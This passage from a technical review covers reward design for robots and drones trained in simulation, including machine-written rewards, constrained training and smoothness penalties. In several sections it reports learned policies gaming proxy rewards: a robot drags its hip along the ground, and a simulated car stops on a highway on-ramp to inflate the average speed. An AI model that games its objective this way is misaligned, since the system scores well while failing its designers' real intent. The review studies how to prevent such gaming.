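| Safety-instructed | GPT-4's ranges, best | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Human-designed | human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The policies in the first two rows differ only in their reward, and neither was trained with randomized physics. Changing the reward raised the robot's speed from 0.00 to 1.21 m/s. The policy trained on the plain reward had moved in the simulator by dragging three feet and a hip along the ground, and this gait failed at once on the real floor. Ma and colleagues explain that a generic smoothness term does not rule out awkward movement. They did not remove the safety terms one at a time, so it is unknown whether the height,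 tilt or joint-limit term made the difference.

The machine-written reward was not clearly better than the human one. With the same human-designed randomization, the two rewards led to speeds of 1.35 and 1.32 m/s, well within the spread between trials. The full method's advantage therefore seems to come from its randomization ranges. The average of 1.66 is also the fairer figure to compare with 1.32, since the 1.83 belongs to the best of 16 configurations, chosen by its performance on the robot. (The human design had a handicap as well: its policy had learned to follow a whole range of speeds, while the others trained for 2 m/s only.)

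The table has no results for the plain reward with randomized physics because Ma and colleagues never tested that combination. Varying the friction might have stopped a dragged hip from increasing the reward in the simulator too, in which case better physics would have fixed the same problem as the safety terms. The plain reward also scores the fall far below the simulated run. A robot that stays at the start earns at most 0.14 points per step, compared with up to 0.99 at the speed it reached in the simulator. By the test of scoring both runs on the proxy reward, this is a fault in the physics, and the safety terms worked by steering the policy away from movements that were simulated incorrectly.

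The results were less clear-cut on a second task, in which a robot hand had to turn a cube in its palm for 20 seconds without seeing it. The policy from the human design turned the cube by 3.24 radians, about half a revolution, and never dropped it. On average, the machine-designed policies turned it by 4.67 radians but held on to it for only 16.3 seconds. The best of them reached 9.39 radians with no drops. The test changed the reward and the randomization together, so it can't separate their effects.

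### The same reward with bad randomization

Ma and colleagues limited the randomization ranges GPT-4 could choose. They first took a policy trained without randomization and changed one physical parameter at a time until the policy stopped working. GPT-4 then picked narrower ranges within those where the policy still worked. For friction, for example, the policy worked from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 in one configuration.

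They repeated the procedure twice without this guidance, once giving GPT-4 no ranges and once giving it very wide ones. The wide ranges allowed changes to gravity large enough to cancel or double it. They used the safety-instructed reward throughout. In each version, 15 of the 16 policies were "jerky and dangerous" on the robot, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors. The average speeds were 0.09 and 0.08 m/s. Because the researchers counted failures as zero, the one policy that worked in each version must have walked at about 1.3 or 1.4 m/s.

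Safety terms in the reward therefore don't guarantee safe behaviour, but this doesn't mean the formula is wrong. The training curves show that these policies also learned poorly in the simulator, where the physics varied too much for any single policy to handle. A reward can shape behaviour only if training succeeds in increasing it, so a policy that never learned to collect the points for smoothness won't necessarily move smoothly.

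Randomization affected the strain on the motors even when training went well. When Ma and colleagues used the full tolerated ranges, the robot averaged 1.43 m/s but applied more torque at the hips than with GPT-4's narrower ranges. They attribute this mainly to the wide range of friction. A policy that must handle both very slippery and very sticky ground pushes harder than necessary on an ordinary floor, and the reward had no torque term to discourage this.

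### Checking the gait on video

A person who watched the simulated robot drag its hip would have rejected the plain reward without any hardware test. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rewards, and a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviews videos of the trained policies and describes where the movement departs from the request. The system stores every reward with its policy and these comments, so it can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. The paper's motivating example is a robot that should trot but drags its hind legs while pulling itself along with its front legs, and still earns a high reward for forward motion.

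The full system averaged 51 per cent for correct leg coordination across three simulated gaits. It scored 11 per cent without the stored history, and 2 per cent without either the history or the video comments. Each figure comes from a single search for a reward, so luck may account for part of the difference.

In the final evaluation, a panel of three other models rated video of a competing method's trot 3.94 out of 5, but it scored 0.0 per cent on a measure that combines survival, speed, coordination and smoothness. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that such ratings cannot establish correct coordination and should be used alongside measurements.

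They also ran their trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2, the Go1's successor, for seven or eight trials. The diagonal pairs of legs still moved together, though the manufacturer's controller kept them more closely synchronized. The policy had smoother foot contacts and less abrupt joint movement than the manufacturer's controller. Its rhythm was also more regular than a policy trained on a hand-written reward produced. The test shows that one machine-written reward can transfer well, but not whether the video check was the reason, because they ran no policy trained on a rival machine-written reward on the robot.

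Other systems let people or the robot do the checking. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, describes Language to Rewards, in which a controller plans movements in real time for a machine-written reward, so the user sees the result at once and can correct the request. *HuGo* (2026) avoids writing a reward for each new task. Its language model writes a program that sends commands to an already trained walking policy, then revises the program based on what happens. One program did worse on the real humanoid than in the simulator, and three rounds of revision on the hardware raised its success rate from 20 to 90 per cent. These revisions don't change the walking policy, however, so any flaws it learned in training remain.

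### Limits instead of penalties

A penalty needs a weight, no matter who writes the formula. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a project with a real four-legged robot, uses fixed weights that range from 10 for a regular gait to 0.0005 for joint torque. These weights have no meaning on their own, and engineers find them by trial and error. Engineers can instead set a limit and let the training algorithm find the weight.

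The mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, it has one or more cost functions. A cost might be 1 at every step on which a joint is outside its safe range and 0 otherwise. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ its expected discounted cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an engineer who will accept a violation on 2.5 per cent of steps sets $d = 0.025/(1-0.99) = 2.5$.

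A common way to solve the problem is to train the policy on $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)$ and to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ as training proceeds:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier acts as a penalty weight. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it, and $\eta$ sets how fast it changes.

Suppose a robot can walk at any speed $v$ up to 2 m/s. It earns $4v - v^2$ points a minute, and its joints leave their safe range $4v$ times a minute. The engineer will accept 4 of these violations a minute. With a penalty of $w$ points per violation, the robot earns the most points at a speed of $2-2w$.

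- **Too weak.** With $w = 0.1$ the robot walks at 1.8 m/s and commits 7.2 violations a minute.
- **Too strong.** With $w = 1$ it stands still.
- **Adaptive.** The multiplier starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.05. Its next values are 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39, and it settles at 0.5. The robot slows from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, where it commits exactly 4 violations.

An engineer who happened to try $w = 0.5$ would have got the same robot, but that weight would need retuning for a different robot, even if the limit on violations stayed the same. Suppose a heavier robot commits $8v$ violations a minute. With the old weight of 0.5 it stands still, whereas the multiplier settles at 0.375 and the robot walks at 0.5 m/s, again with 4 violations a minute.

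The multiplier can also oscillate. With $\eta = 0.3$ in the same example, it jumps between 0 and 1.2 forever, and the original robot alternates between full speed and standing still. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, note that this kind of instability is a known weakness of multiplier methods. They instead use a barrier, which adds $\log(d - C(\pi))/t$ to the objective for each limit. This term drops steeply as $C(\pi)$ approaches the limit $d$, and the constant $t$ sets how close to the limit the drop begins. An untrained policy breaks most limits, so the algorithm starts with looser ones and tightens them as the policy improves.

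### Eleven limits for seven robots

Kim and colleagues kept only three reward terms, for following the speed command, using little torque and moving smoothly. They replaced the rest with eleven limits on joint angles, speeds and torques, contact between the body and the ground, the height and tilt of the trunk, foot slip, gait timing and similar matters. Several limits are set in ordinary units. For example, to make a robot lift its feet by at least 10 cm, an engineer enters 0.1 metres. That limit would also have ruled out the dragged feet in the DrEureka simulator.

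They illustrate the saving with a small exercise. A simulated robot is rewarded only for speed and low torque, and an engineer wants to keep its body off the ground, stop its feet slipping and keep it trotting. The next table shows some of the attempts. Every row except the first and last includes a penalty of 10,000 for body contact, a value that took three tries to find.

| Setting | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
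|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and torque only | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Slip penalty of 100 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Slip penalty of 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Slip penalty of 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| All three penalties, ninth attempt | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| All three limits, third attempt | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

A weight of 100 on the slipping penalty was too weak, and a weight of 10,000 was so strong that the robot lost speed. Adding the gait penalty then made slipping worse again, because each weight matters only relative to the others. When the engineer used limits instead of penalties, adding one per attempt, none needed adjusting. The exercise was designed to show limits at their best, but the interaction between penalties is real.

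The same framework trained six four-legged robots and a humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, in simulation. Only the reward's torque weight changed between robots, though some limits changed with the robots' size. When Kim and colleagues used a twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo, their own four-legged robot, on an ANYmal twice as heavy, the ANYmal walked badly. Using limits still required some tuning. Raibo followed speed commands less accurately with the three-term reward than with the twelve-term one until the researchers changed the form of the three-term reward's speed term and adjusted the weights.

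Raibo also walked outdoors for about 25 minutes while its sensors recorded three of the quantities that had limits. Joint angles were out of range in 0.7 per cent of readings, joint speeds in 0.1 per cent and torques in 0.2 per cent, all below the 2.5 per cent allowed for each. The sensors could not directly measure whether the robot stayed within the other limits.

For a self-driving car, the designer would set a limit on the crash rate, and the algorithm would work out the penalty needed to meet it. The published crash penalties implied an acceptable crash rate only by accident. Setting a limit would still require a simulator that gets the crash rate right.

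### Charging for the simulator's uncertainty

The last condition is the weak point of any limit enforced in simulation. If the robot in the invented example commits $5v$ violations a minute in reality instead of $4v$, it exceeds its limit by a quarter at 1 m/s, and nothing in training would have revealed the excess.

Randomized physics doesn't solve this. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, to which illustrative numbers have been added here. In every simulator, one action leads to a rewarding but unsafe state with a probability of 55 per cent, and a second action does so with a probability of 50 per cent. Both are within the limit of 55 per cent, so training picks the first, which earns more. In reality, both actions are 5 percentage points riskier, so the first breaks the limit at 60 per cent, while the second would have met it at 55 per cent.

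Their remedy is an extra charge wherever the simulator is unreliable. They first prove a relative of the simulation lemma. If $C_{sim}$ is the average cost over the randomized simulators, the cost in reality satisfies

$$C_{real}(\pi) \le C_{sim}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,D(\pi).$$

$D(\pi)$ is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality, over the states the policy visits. $L$ bounds how much the future cost can change when the state changes a little. If a policy's cost in the simulator plus this extra amount is within the limit, its cost in reality is also within the limit.

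Computing $D$ requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step it copies the current state into several simulators with different physical parameters, applies the same action in all of them and measures the variance $u$ of the resulting states. It then trains the policy with $c + \kappa u$ in place of the cost $c$, where $\kappa$ sets how cautious the policy is. The robot learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on the exact friction or motor strength, such as those that bring it close to stumbling. In the invented example, a penalty that raised the cost from $4v$ to $5v$ would slow the robot to 0.8 m/s, a speed at which the real robot stays within its limit.

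The guarantee holds if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. To show that disagreement among simulators can provide such a penalty, As and colleagues assume that reality is close to the mixture of simulators, that the range of states is bounded, and that the simulators' predictions always differ at least a little. Even then, the bound includes a term for the mismatch between reality and the mixture, and adding simulators doesn't remove it. A large enough $\kappa$ can cover this term, but the size needed depends on quantities that nobody knows before deployment. $L$ is also a problem because it becomes enormous for a robot about to tip over. The theorem doesn't guarantee good performance either, and a high $\kappa$ may leave no policy that satisfies the limit.

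### SPiDR on a car and a walking robot

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder impacts had a higher cost. The Go1 followed speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 on any step when a joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization kept the cost within its limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limit. They followed commands on the Go1 about as well as the other policies did, and they did better on the car, where the other policies drove faster and overshot the goal.

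A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the one the robot must meet. On the real car, this reduced violations but not by enough, even with a limit of zero, which the training algorithm could not satisfy. A stricter limit applies the same caution everywhere, while the disagreement penalty concentrates it on risky movements. SPiDR also looked far better than RAMU, an earlier method for cautious training, with which the Go1 fell in most trials. This comparison is weaker evidence because RAMU trained on a single simulator without randomization.

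As and colleagues describe the transfer as zero-shot, meaning that it needs no practice on the real robot. But they advise choosing $\kappa$ by starting with a high value, testing it on the robot, and lowering it until the violations match the limit. Every test can be safe if the first value is high enough, but good final performance depends on these real trials. They compared four settings between 45 and 65 on the real car, and at 45 the car stayed within the limit and still reached the goal.

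Raibo stayed within its limits outdoors without any such penalty, probably in part because of how it was trained. A multiplier settles where the cost equals the limit, so any error in the simulator can push the real robot over. Kim and colleagues' barrier leaves a margin. In simulation, their policy had joint angles out of range on only 1.5 per cent of readings, against a limit of 2.5 per cent. When they tried a method without a barrier, its policy was right at several limits. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different robots, costs and limits. The limit on the Go1 is a precaution that rules out the outer quarter of a joint's range, where the joint can still move, so breaking it does not amount to an accident.

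Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error that they all share. In one simulated test, the training cars all lacked tyre forces that the test car had, yet SPiDR was still the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. Tyre slip matters most in fast, violent manoeuvres. The simulators presumably disagreed about those manoeuvres for other reasons, so the penalty for disagreement happened to discourage them anyway. An omitted effect that builds up during ordinary walking is harder to catch.

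### Hot motors

Motor heat is one such effect. *SLIM* (2025), a project that mounted an arm on a Go1, warns that a very hot motor on this robot leads to unpredictable and dangerous walking. Neither of the machine-written rewards for the Go1 has a term for temperature or torque. In *FALCON* (2025), a humanoid carried more than 3 kg per arm in a simulator that capped the motors' torque but did not model their temperature. On the real robot, the wrist motors overheated when the same policy carried more than about 2 kg per arm for long. The policy could still pull a heavy cart, which needs only short bursts of force.

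A policy that ignores motor temperature can appear to work well if the motors start cool. In *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), simulated robots used such a policy to carry 3 kg over stairs and slopes. They succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time when their motors started cool or moderately warm, but about 70 per cent of them overheated when the motors started at 58 °C.

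*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) adds a temperature term to the reward. With $T$ for a motor's temperature, $\dot T$ for the rate at which it rises and $T_{\max}$ for the highest permitted value, the term costs nothing as long as

$$\dot T \le k\,(T_{\max}-T),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. A cool motor may heat up quickly, and the closer it gets to the maximum, the more slowly it may go on warming. The condition has the form of a limit, but the term enters the reward as a penalty with a fixed weight of 2, so engineers must still choose the weight. They must also put temperature into the simulator, because without it the term has nothing to measure.

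## Racing drones whose motors overheated on real flights

Motors can also overheat under a light load if their commands change too fast. A group at Boston University had this problem with a small racing drone. In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced the drone's standard flight controller with a neural network trained in a simulator, and the drone flew well enough to do rolls and flips. But in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) report that only one of dozens of policies trained this way was controllable on the real drone. With that policy, the motors ran so hot that the researchers had to limit their tests.

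A quadcopter steers by running its four propellers at different speeds. The pilot's sticks set how fast the drone should rotate about each of three axes, and the controller converts this into four motor signals between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). Most drones use a PID controller, a fixed formula that combines the current error in rotation rate, its sum over time and its rate of change. Neuroflight replaced this formula with a neural network whose inputs were the error and its change since the previous step.

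Koch and colleagues explain that a rapidly switching control signal can destroy a motor. The electronics keep forcing the motor to change speed, which drives a large current through its windings and heats them. The heat breaks down the insulation on the wires, causing a short circuit that burns out the motor. A quadcopter that loses a motor in the air usually crashes, so this wear is a safety problem even if the drone follows the pilot's commands perfectly until then.

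### The five-term reward

At first the reward depended only on the tracking error. Koch and colleagues compare the resulting controller to an over-tuned PID controller, which constantly corrects itself. They added rewards for low motor signals and for small changes between consecutive signals, and in simulation the changes shrank by 88 per cent. Other penalties had unwanted effects. Penalising the number of oscillations, for example, could produce a slow square wave, which oscillates less often but still swings between extremes.

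In his doctoral thesis, *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch (2019) built a more accurate simulation of the drone and revised the reward again, making it a sum of five terms. In these terms, $y_t^{(i)}$ is the signal to motor $i$ at step $t$, $\bar y_t$ is the average of the four signals, and $e_t$ is the error in rotation rate.

- **Smoothness:** $-100\,\max_i \lvert y_t^{(i)}-y_{t-1}^{(i)}\rvert$ subtracts points for the largest change in any motor's signal.
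- **Low power on target:** $1000\,(1-\bar y_t)$ applies only while the error is below a threshold, and rewards the policy for staying there with little power.
- **Progress:** $\lVert e_{t-1}\rVert-\lVert e_t\rVert$ rewards any reduction in the error.
- **Too much power:** $-10^9\sum_i\max(y_t^{(i)}-1,\,0)$ penalises signals above full power.
- **Motors off:** $-10^9$ for each motor whose signal is exactly zero while the pilot is commanding a rotation.

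The low-power term makes up for a limitation of the simulator, which held the drone in place by its centre and only let it rotate. A drone held this way stays still whenever all four motors get the same signal, even one strong enough to send a real drone shooting upwards.

The weights give smoothness little influence on the score. As long as the signals stay between 0 and 1, the smoothness term subtracts at most 100 points per step. Suppose a policy keeps the drone on target by switching all four motors between 0.04 and 0.64 at every step. It receives an average of 660 points per step for low power and loses 60 for roughness. A policy that holds the signals steady at 0.34 keeps all 660, so the rough policy scores only 9 per cent lower. By contrast, exceeding full power by a thousandth on one motor subtracts a million points. Mysore and colleagues argue that terms on such different scales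 interfere with each other during training. They found that minor changes to the network or the simulator could make training fail.

### How tracking turns into vibration

Rough control can arise even in a much simpler task. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to follow a target along a line. The policy sees its distance $s$ from the target and moves by its action $a$, so the ideal action is $a=s$. The task has no noise, lag or complicated physics, but standard learning algorithms still produced policies that gave a strong command in one direction or the other, almost like an on-off switch, and jumped back and forth across the target.

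Suppose commands can't exceed 1 and the target is 0.4 away. A full command overshoots by 0.6, a full command back leaves the policy 0.4 short again, and the cycle repeats. The average error is 0.5 when it could be zero, so this behaviour doesn't maximise the tracking reward. But full commands are right when the target is far away, and a policy that learns this early will earn a decent reward. Mysore and colleagues suspect that always giving full commands is then a local optimum that training fails to escape.

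On a drone, the tracking reward discourages rapid switching even less, because the propellers can't follow it. Suppose a policy switches a motor's signal between 0 and 1 every millisecond, and the motor has a time constant of 30 milliseconds (the time it takes to cover about 63 per cent of a change in speed). The motor's speed then stays between 49 and 51 per cent of its maximum. The drone rotates almost exactly as it would with a steady signal of 0.5, so the tracking reward is almost the same, but the electronics have to handle a full swing every millisecond. Motors this slow are realistic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Quadcopter Controller* (2024) describes motor delays on the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, that are considerably longer than its usual control interval.

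Sensor noise and motor lag keep the switching going. A policy that responds steeply to small errors will change a motor's signal drastically when the gyroscope reading is off by a few degrees per second. Because of the lag, the drone may have rotated past the target by the time a correction takes effect, so the policy reverses the correction. Koch and colleagues added noise to the simulated gyroscope and saw less oscillation in the real motors, presumably because steep responses then lowered the reward in training too.

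A smoothness penalty in the reward doesn't necessarily prevent this. The change in a signal is roughly the steepness of the policy's response multiplied by the change in its sensor readings. Simulated readings change gradually, so a policy can respond steeply and still keep its signals smooth in simulation. Suppose it raises a motor's signal by 0.1 for every degree per second of error. If the simulated reading changes by 0.1 degrees per second between steps, the signal changes by 0.01 and the smoothness term subtracts 1 point. If noise shifts the real reading by 5 degrees per second, the signal jumps by 0.5 and the same term would subtract 50 points. The formula would still score the real drone correctly, but the policy never trained on readings like these.

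### RE+AL: a new reward and new training conditions

Mysore and colleagues call their first repair RE+AL. They kept Koch's improved simulator and replaced the five terms with three, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = (r_s\, r_u\, r_c)^{1/3}.$$

The tracking term $r_s$ falls from 1 to 0 as the error grows from 0 to 300 degrees per second. The power term $r_u$ is highest when every motor's signal is 0.34, the average signal when a PID controller kept the drone hovering. The smoothness term $r_c$ falls as the signals change more between steps. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each term.) As in DrEureka's walking reward, a very low score on one term greatly reduces the whole product. The policy that switches its motors between 0.04 and 0.64 scores 0.7 for power and 0.4 for smoothness, so even with perfect tracking its reward is now 0.65 instead of 1.

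On the real drone, the strongest high-frequency oscillation in the motor signals dropped from about 330 Hz with Neuroflight to 130 Hz with RE+AL, and became much weaker. RE+AL's network made about 730 decisions a second. If Neuroflight's policy ran at the same rate, its oscillation was close to the maximum of 365 Hz, at which the signal reverses at every decision. The average current fell from 22.87 to 5.86 amperes, and tracking improved slightly. All the RE+AL policies could fly, and training took 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

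The improvement can't be credited to the new reward alone, because the researchers changed several other things at the same time. They gave the network the drone's actual rotation rate and the previous motor signals as inputs. Neuroflight's network had no record of the last signal it sent, which made it hard to keep the next signal close to it. The researchers also replaced training commands that stayed constant for seconds with ones that varied continuously, as a pilot's do. They stopped training early because they had noticed that longer training made the motor signals noisier on the real drone. They did not fly a policy with only one of these changes.

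They did test multiplication separately, on four simulated benchmark tasks with three learning algorithms. With multiplied rewards, results varied less between training runs in 19 of 24 comparisons. On a simulated running robot, some policies trained on the usual summed reward earned more for progress by pushing their joints to the limit more often, and multiplication prevented this. These results support the claim that multiplied rewards make training more consistent, but they don't show how much of the improvement in the drone's motor signals came from multiplication.

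### CAPS: penalising the network's own roughness

The group's other repair, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), leaves smoothness out of the reward. The reward covers only tracking and a minimum level of thrust, and the learning algorithm maximises

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

Here $J$ is the usual training objective, $\pi(s)$ is the set of motor signals the policy chooses for the input $s$, and $\bar s_t$ is $s_t$ with random noise added. The temporal penalty, weighted by $\lambda_T$, applies when the motor signals change from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, weighted by $\lambda_S$, applies when the policy responds differently to nearly identical inputs, so it directly limits how steeply the motor signals change with the input.

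When a penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm has to estimate from experience how the policy's actions affect the total reward, and its estimate can be poor. The CAPS penalties depend only on the network's outputs, so the algorithm can calculate which adjustments will reduce them. The spatial penalty also covers readings that never occurred in the simulated flight but are close to ones that did. In the one-dimensional task, CAPS brought the policy much closer to the ideal $a=s$.

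The next table gives the drone results. Roughness is the average frequency in the motor signals, weighted by amplitude and scaled by the sampling rate, so a higher number means faster switching.

| Controller | Roughness, simulator | Roughness, flight | Current, flight (A) | Tracking error, flight (deg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.29 | 0.40 | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| Neuroflight, best policy | 3.23 | 4.30 | 22.87 | 5.19 |
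| Temporal penalty only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.59 | 7.82 |
| Spatial penalty only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 14.85 |
| Both (CAPS) | 0.021 | 0.16 | 4.86 | 9.28 |

CAPS drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, which is the source of the paper's "almost 80%" saving in power. With the 1.5 ampere-hour battery that Koch and colleagues list for the drone, that would extend a flight from about 4 minutes to about 18. Compared with the PID controller, CAPS drew 40 per cent less current. All ten CAPS policies could fly, but their error in following the pilot's commands was almost twice Neuroflight's. RE+AL drew about the same current as CAPS, given how much both varied between policies, and followed commands more accurately.

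Policies trained with only the temporal penalty are the clearest case of smoothness that didn't carry over to hardware. They were five times smoother than the PID controller in the simulator but almost three times rougher in flight. Adding the spatial penalty cut the roughness in flight from 1.10 to 0.16, which fits the explanation that steep responses to noisy readings cause the problem.

In the RE+AL paper, Mysore and colleagues write that Neuroflight's five-term reward consistently led to smooth control in simulation. But according to the table, the best Neuroflight policy was already 11 times rougher than the PID controller in the simulator, and its roughness increased by only another third in flight. Perhaps it looked smooth next to earlier versions. Comparing its motor signals with a PID controller's would still have revealed the problem before anyone flew it. The tracking error did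 not reveal the problem, since it was even lower in flight than in the simulator (5.19 against 7.30 degrees per second).

Mysore and colleagues tried a simpler fix in the one-dimensional task, which was to filter the signals sent to the motors, using filters they had tuned on a PID controller. Some filters caused overshoot and oscillation, and one led to a complete loss of control. A filter delays the response to each command, and the network had been trained with immediate responses. Training with the filter in place worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

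### Smoothness in later drone studies

Smoothness penalties have since become common, though researchers disagree on what to penalise. In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods on a real Crazyflie that had to fly figures of eight at three speeds. The numbers are average distances from the intended path in metres.

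| Method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes in the command | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Penalise large commands | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.110 |
| Penalise acceleration | 0.183 | 0.329 | failed |
| Penalise jerk (change in acceleration) | 0.024 | 0.047 | failed |
| Penalise snap (change in jerk) | 0.026 | failed | failed |
| Clip extreme commands | 0.035 | 0.077 | 0.310 |
| Filter the commands | failed | failed | failed |

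The best method penalised the change between consecutive commands, as Neuroflight's smoothness term did. The form of that term was therefore probably sound, and its weight more of a problem. Chen and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.4 relative to the task reward after flying policies with several weights. At 0.2 some of the fast flights failed, while larger weights made the drone too sluggish to follow the path closely. The right compromise depended on the real drone's behaviour, which is hard to know from simulation alone. (Their policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller ran the motors. They also measured only tracking, so the table doesn't show which method is easiest on the hardware.)

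*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty. Jerky flight can be optimal under idealised physics, but it strains real rotors and transfers poorly to drones with different masses or motors. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) uses temporal and spatial penalties like those in CAPS and also penalises large motor signals, citing overheating and mechanical failure.

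Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, go further and use two rewards, one to train policies for simulated tests and a gentler one to train policies for real aircraft. The gentler reward raises the penalty on changes in the motor commands from 0.1 to 0.5 and gives less reward for precision. The position terms alone give 0.82 more points a step for removing the last 10 cm of error under the simulation reward, and 0.32 more under the gentler one. They report that they found the bias towards smoother control important for real flights.

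In real flights, three six-rotor aircraft trained with the gentler reward strayed an average of 13 to 21 cm from the intended path. The researchers don't report real flights with the simulation reward, and they also added sensor noise and delay when training for the real aircraft, so the effect of the gentler reward alone is unknown. Their simulator already modelled motor lag, so the change in the reward must have been making up for something else, such as noise or differences between the real motors and the model.

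### Was it the reward or the motor physics?

The best evidence against Neuroflight's reward is that both repairs worked without better motor physics. RE+AL used Koch's simulator and CAPS built on the same training pipeline, and both brought the current below that of a PID controller. Koch had already tried to improve the physics by weighing the drone's parts, modelling their shapes and calculating the propellers' thrust, but the best policy still overheated the motors. That policy was also rough in the simulator, which is further evidence against the reward. Neuroflight's reward is mostly a case of a formula that is wrong everywhere, and people missed the error because rough signals did no damage in the simulator.

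The simulator's physics could reasonably be blamed too, though mistakes in modelling motor lag had small effects in tests. Koch notes that most quadcopter research assumes motors respond instantly. Molchanov, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real*, argue that this is unrealistic for the erratic signals of an untrained network, and they simulated motor lag and noise so that policies couldn't exploit the simplification. When they trained a policy without the lag, its average error on a real Crazyflie rose from 0.19 to 0.21 metres. Leaving out sensor and motor noise raised it to 0.24. Chen and colleagues found that misjudging the motor's time constant by 30 per cent raised the error from 0.028 to 0.036 metres, while the same mistake in the drone's mass made the flight fail.

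The results of Molchanov and colleagues also make it less clear that the reward was to blame. Their reward penalised position error, rotation and large motor signals but not changes in those signals, and they still saw no significant oscillation in flight. However, they looked for it in the drone's tilt, where rapid switching of the motors hardly shows, and they chose which policies to fly partly by how smooth they looked in simulation. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report motor temperature or current, so their results show that motor lag matters little for tracking but leave open whether it matters for wear.

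Mysore and colleagues measured the error in their simulator by replaying motor signals from 160 half-second pieces of real flight. After 3 milliseconds, the simulated rotation rate differed from the real one by about 3 degrees per second, and the difference kept growing. They consider this accurate enough because the controller gets a new reading every 1.4 milliseconds and uses only the latest two. Their reasoning plausibly explains why tracking transferred well, but it is less convincing for vibration, because a single cycle at 130 Hz takes almost 8 milliseconds and a motor's lag can last even longer. RE+AL's signals had practically no oscillation in simulation but were noisier in flight, so errors in the simulated physics or noise probably account for much of the vibration that remained after the repair.

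Neither repair dealt with heat directly. Changes in the motor signal are only a proxy for it, and a policy that held a motor at full power would have a smooth signal but still heat the motor. Koch's simulator interface has fields for each motor's current and temperature, but he trained with the rotation rate as the only sensor reading. A reward based on current or temperature would need a motor model that calculates them realistically. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) describes a more detailed drone model for training and varies its motor dynamics by 20 per cent. However, even the motor dynamics are hard to check in flight because the drone can't measure its own motor speeds.

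## Simulated highway merging with coarser and finer actions

Longer training made the drone policies' motor signals noisier. When the reward is faulty, larger networks or finer actions can also make behaviour worse. In the best-known example from Pan and colleagues, a simulated self-driving car learns to stop on a highway on-ramp and stay there. Their study also comes closest to testing Da and colleagues' claim that coarse actions in a simulator affect the reward.

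### Why a stopped car raises the average speed

The experiment used Flow, software that connects reinforcement learning to the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the simulated cars follow a fixed model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get close to the car ahead. The policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars, based on the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. Where a ramp joins the highway, merging cars force others to brake, and the braking spreads backwards as stop-and-go waves.

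The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with a similar measure, the average speed of the cars. Policies with small networks let the ramp car merge, but those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to brake.

Suppose there are 16 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 17 drive at 20 m/s. If it stops, the others continue at 25 m/s, and the average speed is $16 \times 25/17 = 23.5$ m/s. Over a 700-metre stretch, merging gives every car a commute of 35 seconds. If the ramp car stops for ten minutes instead, 16 cars take 28 seconds and one takes at least 600, an average of about 62. Average speed, the proxy, improves by 18 per cent while the average commute gets 76 per cent longer. One stopped car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed can't fall below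 zero, but it can lengthen the average commute without limit.

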